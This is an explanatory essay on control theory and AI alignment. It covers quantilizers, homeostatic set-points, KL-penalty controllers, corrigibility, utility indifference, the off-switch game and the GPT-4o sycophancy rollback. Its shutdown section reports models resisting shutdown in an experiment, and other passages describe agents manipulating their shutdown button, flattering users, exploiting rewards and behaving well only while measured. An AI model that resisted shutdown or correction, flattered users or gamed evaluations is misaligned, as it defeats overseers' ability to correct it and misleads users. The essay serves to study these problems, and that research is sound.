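The quantilizer's guarantee is stronger because it limits every option separately, but each limit is relative to how often the trusted source chooses that option. If the source causes a disaster once in a million plans, a quantilizer that uses the top thousandth may cause one once in a thousand. The quantilizer must also choose among complete plans, because an agent that separately picks from the top tenth at each of five steps could make a bad sequence 100,000 times as likely. Best-of-n has a similar limit, since drawing ten drafts can't make a bad draft more than ten times as likely to appear. These limits also prevent both methods from often producing something the source would almost never produce, such as a cure nobody has thought of.

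Satisficing does best in the table only because the program takes the first acceptable answer from a source that rarely produces flattering ones. The threshold doesn't determine which acceptable answer the program takes, so a maximizer also meets it, as does a program that picks the flattering answer every time.

### Holding several things at set-points

The other approach is to make too much count as a failure. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas, one of the BioBlue researchers, proposes modelling an AI system's goals on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature and water within healthy ranges. Each goal has a set-point, and the agent minimizes a weighted sum of squared deviations:

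penalty = Σ weight × (actual level − set-point)²

Suppose an animal needs one unit of food and one of water. If the objective adds the two amounts, two units of food and no water scores the same as one of each. If the objective instead penalizes squared deviations from these set-points, one of each has a penalty of 0 and the unbalanced diet has a penalty of 2. Squaring also makes large deviations matter more. Reducing a deviation from 10 to 9 removes 19 points of penalty, while reducing one from 1 to 0 removes only 1, so the animal should work on whichever need is furthest from its set-point.

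Pihlakas expects such an agent, when asked for 100 paperclips, to make about 100 and then stop if its other goals are also satisfied. This is stricter than giving each extra paperclip less value, which still leaves some reason to make more. The proposal suits quantities with a real optimum, such as stock, temperature or dose. It suits open-ended work such as disease research less well, since nobody knows the right set-point for progress. Pihlakas accepts that some goals will remain unbounded and suggests giving them diminishing returns.

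Several practical problems remain. An agent that balances eating and drinking at every instant would spend its time walking between the food and the water, so it has to tolerate some imbalance for a while. The agent could also spend all its effort on a set-point it can't reach, because that goal always has the largest deviation. A reward that describes a regulator also doesn't guarantee that the model will behave like one, as the runaway levels in the BioBlue experiments showed.

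### Regulators inside training

Training already combines the two forms. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to write in particular styles, using a reward model and a KL penalty. With the same β, different runs ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, they therefore let a controller adjust β:

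error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 6 nats and the reading is 9, the error is 0.5. The limit cuts this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 adjustments. If the reading is 5.4, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment.

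The paper calls this a proportional controller because each percentage change in β is proportional to the error. But the changes to β accumulate, so it works like the integral control described earlier and can hold the divergence at its target. The language model still maximizes its reward, while the controller regulates the divergence. With a constant β, nothing holds the divergence at a set level, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of it.

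Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models offers the same choice between a term in the objective and a regulator. These models contain many subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Without correction, the router may favour a handful of experts, so the rest learn little and their hardware sits idle. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes two remedies. One adds a term to the training loss:

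total loss = task loss + λ × n × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four equally used experts, n × Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1. If one expert gets 70% and the others 10% each, by both measures, it is 2.08. A large λ evens out the load, but it can also pull the parameters away from what is best for the task.

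The other remedy gives each expert a bias, a number that the program adds to the router's score when choosing experts. The program lowers an expert's bias by a small fixed amount if the expert received more tokens than average, and raises it if the expert received fewer. This method adds no term to the loss, so balancing doesn't compete with the task during gradient descent, but it can still send a token to a less suitable expert.

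This rule makes the same size of correction however large the error is, just as the household furnace is either on or off however cold the room is. If the average load is 250 tokens, an expert with 700 gets the same correction as one with 251. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced the method, found that steps of 0.0001 could correct the load too slowly, while steps of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate late in training. Even a well-chosen step may not balance the load. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that the rule didn't keep the experts in a brain-imaging model balanced, so the developers made each correction proportional to the error and limited the size of the biases.

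### Current practice

Limits on divergence are standard in published work on human feedback. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a KL penalty in the method, and Aouad and colleagues call a divergence budget the consensus recipe. Some work varies this by using a controller to adjust the penalty. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used such a controller and still discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20 nats, because those runs tended to repeat text that exploited the reward. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets the penalty separately for each training example. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores answers along several dimensions and adds a "drift controller" to show developers when training exploits one dimension at the expense of the others.

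The added loss was still the most common load-balancing method in late 2025, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), although DeepSeek had adopted the bias method. All these regulators hold some side condition steady while the model maximizes a score, but none of them gives the model itself a homeostatic goal.

### How regulators fail

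A set-point doesn't prevent a powerful planner from behaving in extreme ways. Suppose an agent has made 100 paperclips but thinks there is a 1% chance that it miscounted by one. Its expected penalty is 0.01. A recount that cuts the chance to 0.1% lowers the penalty to 0.001, and a better counting machine would lower it further. If the agent isn't penalized for using time and materials, it always has a reason to keep checking. Pihlakas recognizes a version of this problem, in which an agent with an overly strong safety goal uses up the universe's resources verifying that it is safe. He proposes giving safety checks diminishing returns too. A designer could also let the agent stop once its expected penalty is small enough.

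A thermostat never carries out extreme plans, because it doesn't search for ways to become more certain of the temperature. The risk comes from combining a set-point with a planner that minimizes the expected deviation from it, because the agent then maximizes accuracy instead of the number of paperclips. An agent told to make exactly 100 paperclips, rather than as many as possible, therefore has no reason to adopt extreme plans for making more, but it still has a reason to adopt them to become more certain that it has made 100.

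Regulators also depend on their sensors. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize articles, the sensor was a group of paid labellers. On Reddit posts, the labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, and on news articles, 84%. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspect the labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. More ratings of the same kind would have reinforced the copying.

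A loop with a good sensor can still push in the wrong direction. During the same project, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line, so that a labeller could halt a run.

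### Limits that nothing can outbid

Some requirements are limits that must never be crossed, rather than quantities to maximize or levels to hold. A doctor shouldn't falsify a record even slightly, however much a patient would like it. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that language models trained with human feedback can never treat such a norm as binding. Sarma says a system governed by norms must have some boundaries that it won't trade against anything else, and an alarm outside its normal processing that stops it when it is about to cross one. Reinforcement learning instead combines every value into a single number. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. And a system that always produces the highest-scoring output never stops, because it moves on to the next best option.

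Sarma rejects both refusal training and separate output filters as repairs. Refusal training only changes the weights, so a clever prompt can still make compliance score higher than refusal. A filter does stop some outputs, but Sarma counts this as managing the system from outside, not as the system governing itself.

The argument's main weakness is its account of the finished model. Sarma describes the output as the result of maximizing reward, but a finished language model doesn't use the reward when it generates text. Training on a single score doesn't imply that the trained network compares everything on a single scale. The tank controller described earlier came from minimizing a cost function, yet it makes no comparisons. We can't tell from the form of the training objective whether a network has learned something like a fixed prohibition, because that depends on the network's mechanism.

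Optimization can also include limits that nothing outweighs. If the van must return by six, a shorter route can't make up for a late return, because the constraint removes late routes before anyone compares distances. Sarma would probably call that constraint external, but whether a filter is outside the system depends on where someone draws the system's boundary. Sarma also specifies what the alarm must do but not how to build it, so a model combined with a program that reliably stops it could meet much of the specification. Sarma cites flattery and invented facts as signs that the alarm is missing, but people do both too, and Sarma treats their failures as lapses in a capacity they still have.

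The arithmetic about 100 and 101 points is correct for any system that adds up its values. If a coding agent must never delete customer records, a penalty of 1,000 points protects them only until a plan that deletes them earns 1,001. Removing the agent's permission to delete them protects them however many points the plan would earn, as long as the agent can't restore the permission.

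## Correcting a system that resists disturbance

A feedback controller counteracts anything that moves its controlled variable, including a person's attempt to correct the result. Suppose a heating controller holds a house at 65°F on a cold day, and someone living there opens a window because they would prefer 60°F. If the controller removes half of any error each hour, then by the earlier formula for steady pushes, the window has to let out 2.5 degrees' worth of heat an hour to bring the house to 60°F. The furnace burns extra gas for as long as the window stays open. With integral control, the house eventually returns to 65°F even with the window open.

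Turning the thermostat dial to 60°F changes the set-point. The same controller that compensated for the open window then brings the house to 60°F and keeps it there.

Opening a big enough window would still lower the temperature, because the furnace can produce only so much heat. But that kind of correction stops working if somebody installs a stronger furnace. Cutting the power also ends the resistance, but then nothing regulates the temperature and the pipes may freeze.

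### An agent told to stop

Suppose a coding agent is halfway through converting a customer database when its user decides to keep the old format. If the user deletes the converted tables, an agent that checks its progress will find them missing and recreate them. Telling the agent to stop should work better if it treats the message as replacing its task, but it may carry on if it treats the message as another obstacle.

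Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which this difference mattered. Thirteen models were working through a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the prompt also instructed them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

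In the first version, the models' only instruction was to solve the problems, so shutdown was a disturbance to that task. The later prompts changed what the models were supposed to achieve. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk but would rather drop it if its owner says so. The dog's preference depends on the request, much as the controller's target depends on the dial. The experiment covered one harmless task, and newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages are little evidence about current agents. The problem has not gone away, though. In October 2026, OpenAI reported misbehaviour by some of its agents that it said might be over-persistence.

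### Why an agent might protect its goal

A thermostat can't move its own dial, but an agent with a good world model may be able to change its own goal. It may also predict what will happen if somebody else changes it. If the agent chooses actions by how well they serve its present goal, a future in which it pursues a different goal will usually score badly. A change that the programmers think of as moving a set-point is therefore, in the agent's calculation, a disturbance to the quantity it maximizes.

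*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with attempts to correct it despite this incentive. Such an agent at least tolerates being altered or shut down, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report that they have broken, and any new agents it builds are also corrigible.

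Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of penalizing the agent for interfering with its shutdown button, because the agent would still have a reason to interfere and would look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

They consider instead an agent that values its task if nobody presses the button and values shutting down if somebody does. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points, shutting down after a press is worth c, and the chance of a press is 50%. By giving up 1 point of its task score, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%:

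| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c |
| Makes a press less likely | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c |
| Makes a press more likely | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7.75, the agent does best by making a button press less likely. If c is above 10.25, it does best by making a press more likely. This could be dangerous, since an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm to get the programmers to press it. The agent leaves the button alone only when c is between these values. If interfering costs 0.1 points instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.78 and 10.03. The range also moves when the agent's prospects change. If they improve so that finishing is worth 20, a value of 10 for shutting down is far too low.

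### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, proposed a correction that moves with the agent's prospects. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives

value of shutting down + expected task value without a press − expected value of shutting down

On average the last two value-of-shutdown terms cancel, so a press is worth exactly what the agent expected from carrying on. The agent therefore has no reason to give up any utility to change the chance of a press. This is called utility indifference.

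Soares and colleagues found two faults in the version they analysed. The first is that the agent won't sacrifice anything to keep itself correctable. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept even the slightest delay to make the machines obey the shutdown button, because the compensation covers whatever it loses by leaving this feature out.

The second problem is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected task value without a press is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make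 heads more likely.

Even a perfect incentive to shut down would not specify what shutting down means. The coding agent could leave the database half converted, finish the current table or restore the old format. Soares and colleagues describe an agent constructing a building. Stopping its machines at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling what it has built could keep parts of the agent running for days.

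### Later proposals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five of Soares's formal requirements across a class of problems that includes cases where the agent can replace its own reward. A design could still work under narrower conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. This method is meant to satisfy four of the requirements directly and the fifth, about new agents, through an extension.

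*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests making shutdown the agent's goal. Developers would make the goal hard to reach, so that an agent would switch itself off only if it were more capable than they expected. The calculation with c above 10.25 shows the danger, since an agent with this goal may try to provoke people into shutting it down if it can't do so itself.

Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause anyone pressing it, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. One of Thornley's proposals is an agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer run. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible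 in whichever they chose.

Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes an agent forgo large gains. Suppose a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it to five. A neutral agent extends only about half its runs, even if the extra three steps would bring in a thousand coins. This is a loss if the agent has to decide for itself how long to work, but it matters less if people decide, because they can extend a useful run without giving the agent a reason to extend it.

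### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that an attempt to stop it gives it information about that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is meant to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

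Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, because the person stops every bad plan. The robot therefore gains 6 points over acting immediately by leaving the switch in working order.

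If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. This is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or 46%. The more confident the robot is, the less error it tolerates:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate above which the robot won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
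| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is completely certain its plan is good gains nothing from a person's judgement. The person can only agree or stop the plan, so the robot treats a press of the switch as a disturbance. An uncertain robot can treat the press as a sensor reading that gives information about whether the plan is good. A thermostat can't make this distinction, because it responds in the same way to a draught and to a person who opens a window on purpose.

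Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive the robot's incentive to wait when its beliefs about the plan follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × probability that the person overrules the robot

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the plan's true value. If the person's decisions don't depend on the plan's value, s is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. This can be the right result, as when a self-driving car is taking a lone toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

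### What the result depends on

A robot that underrates its own evidence waits more often but makes worse choices about what to propose, so designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this drawback grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

The robot's beliefs about the person also have to be accurate. In the second row of the table, suppose the person errs 5% of the time but the robot thinks it is 15%. Waiting is worth 8.98, more than the 8.5 from acting, but the robot calculates that waiting is worth 7.93, so it acts. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey, who showed more generally that a robot with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even inside this framework. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error,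 and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. It describes the original paper's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic.

The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more on its own and then decide.

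The largest assumption concerns the robot's aim. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the result requires a robot that already tries to maximize the person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Uncertainty about some other goal wouldn't make the robot accept correction. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximizes people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

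Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that a request to shut down is good evidence that something is badly wrong, so even an agent that cares only somewhat about human preferences should take it seriously. On this view, anyone who argues that agents will resist shutdown in a catastrophe needs to explain why those agents would care so little about people's wishes. That is a fair demand, but settling the question either way requires evidence about what trained models value, and the methods for getting that evidence are still weak.

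### Developers and users as an outer loop

Correction also depends on the people doing it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a householder who sets a thermostat is in control, and the thermostat is part of the system they use. The thermostat itself isn't in control of anything, because the householder chose its target.

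The definition also covers people who can't dictate every action. A delivery company sets routes and offers bonuses, but its drivers decide how to drive. Similarly, developers choose a language model's rewards and instructions but not its individual answers.

Chin and colleagues divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, each of which can fail:

| Part of the loop | Around a chat model | An everyday failure |
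|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Tests, user ratings, usage data | A bus company cuts a route after counting only the passengers who use its app, and so misses many older people |
| Decision-making | The review before a release | A truck driver sees ice on the road but doesn't slow down |
| Intervention | A new system prompt, a return to an earlier version, retraining | A doctor chooses the right antibiotic, but it arrives after the infection has spread |

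People can therefore lose control of an outcome without any AI system resisting them or gaining control itself. They can also lose it by failing to change a goal that no longer makes sense.

Delay can make this loop overshoot, as it does in heating and gradient descent. Suppose a model flatters users by 1 unit too much, and each week its developers remove the whole excess they measured the week before. The excess then runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and so on, with the model swinging between flattery and rudeness forever. The developers can make smaller corrections or measure faster, though the latter is hard when the effects on users take months to appear.

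### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT replied with affirmations that praised hunger.

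OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 30% of the reward, the honest answer earns more reward, 0.71 to 0.69. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer earns more, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to make flattery more common.

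The ratings measured whether users liked an answer at the time, but could not measure whether it was true or served the user well a month later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Like the thermostat with ovens behind its wall, the loop was holding the wrong quantity at the level people wanted.

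OpenAI had other sensors, but they didn't lead it to correct the error. Its automated tests generally had good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. This was weak confirmation, because a trial that measures whether users like a model can miss the same problems as a reward based on their ratings. The most useful warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

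The correction came in stages:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

The new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm but left the model's parameters unchanged, while restoring the earlier version replaced them. Neither step changed what training rewarded. If OpenAI had kept the same mix of signals, the next round of training would probably have produced flattery again, much as a furnace reheats a room after somebody closes the window. Changing the rewards is like changing the thermostat's setting, and OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added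 tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with behaviour, even when user trials look good.

GPT-4o didn't resist any of this. The difficulty was entirely in the outer loop, where the company relied on a misleading measurement and discounted a better one. The loop still worked because the company had kept the old version and could return to it within a day. If an agent had been sending emails or moving money for those four days, a rollback could not have undone the effects.

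### When there is no model of the plant

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that alignment research should make much more use of formal control theory. Many safety methods come with evidence from particular models but no proof that they will work elsewhere, and researchers rarely study how one method affects another. Perrier proposes dividing an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware up to society, and asking what people can measure and change at each one. This might help with cases like the GPT-4o update, where a change to training affected behaviour in a way that the release tests didn't cover.

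To show how two layers could fit together, Perrier gives a toy model of training and behaviour:

new parameters = old parameters − update + noise

safety score = weighted sum of the parameters + noise

A controller receives only the noisy score. It estimates the parameters with a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining predictions with measurements, and then chooses the update. For this system, engineers can prove that no other controller performs better on average on the same objective.

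The proof depends on knowing the weights in the second equation, which specify how each parameter affects safety. Nobody knows these weights for a language model, and the relationship between its parameters and safety isn't a weighted sum. One of the cost functions in the example also penalizes distance from a set of ideal parameters. Developers who knew the ideal parameters could use them directly and wouldn't need a controller.

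To the objection that real models are too complex for this, Perrier replies that control theory has tools for uncertain systems, including approximate models and controllers that adapt as they run. That is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but even these tools usually need some limits on how wrong their model of the system can be. At a minimum, the designer has to know which way a correction will push the system. A heating engineer knows that burning more gas warms the house. OpenAI, by contrast, expected user ratings to improve its model, but in that update they probably helped make it worse.

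Unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, a capable agent may also predict how its developers will respond to what it does. It can then behave well while they are measuring its behavior and differently afterwards. Perrier suggests handling such cases with game theory, which requires a model of the agent's goals.

Developers may also have no setting that directly controls a model's goal. They choose training data, rewards and prompts, and the model may learn a goal that matches none of them. Doubling the reward for reaching doors would not have corrected the preference for red objects in Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent. The developers would have had to notice what it had learned and add some doors of another colour to the training mazes.
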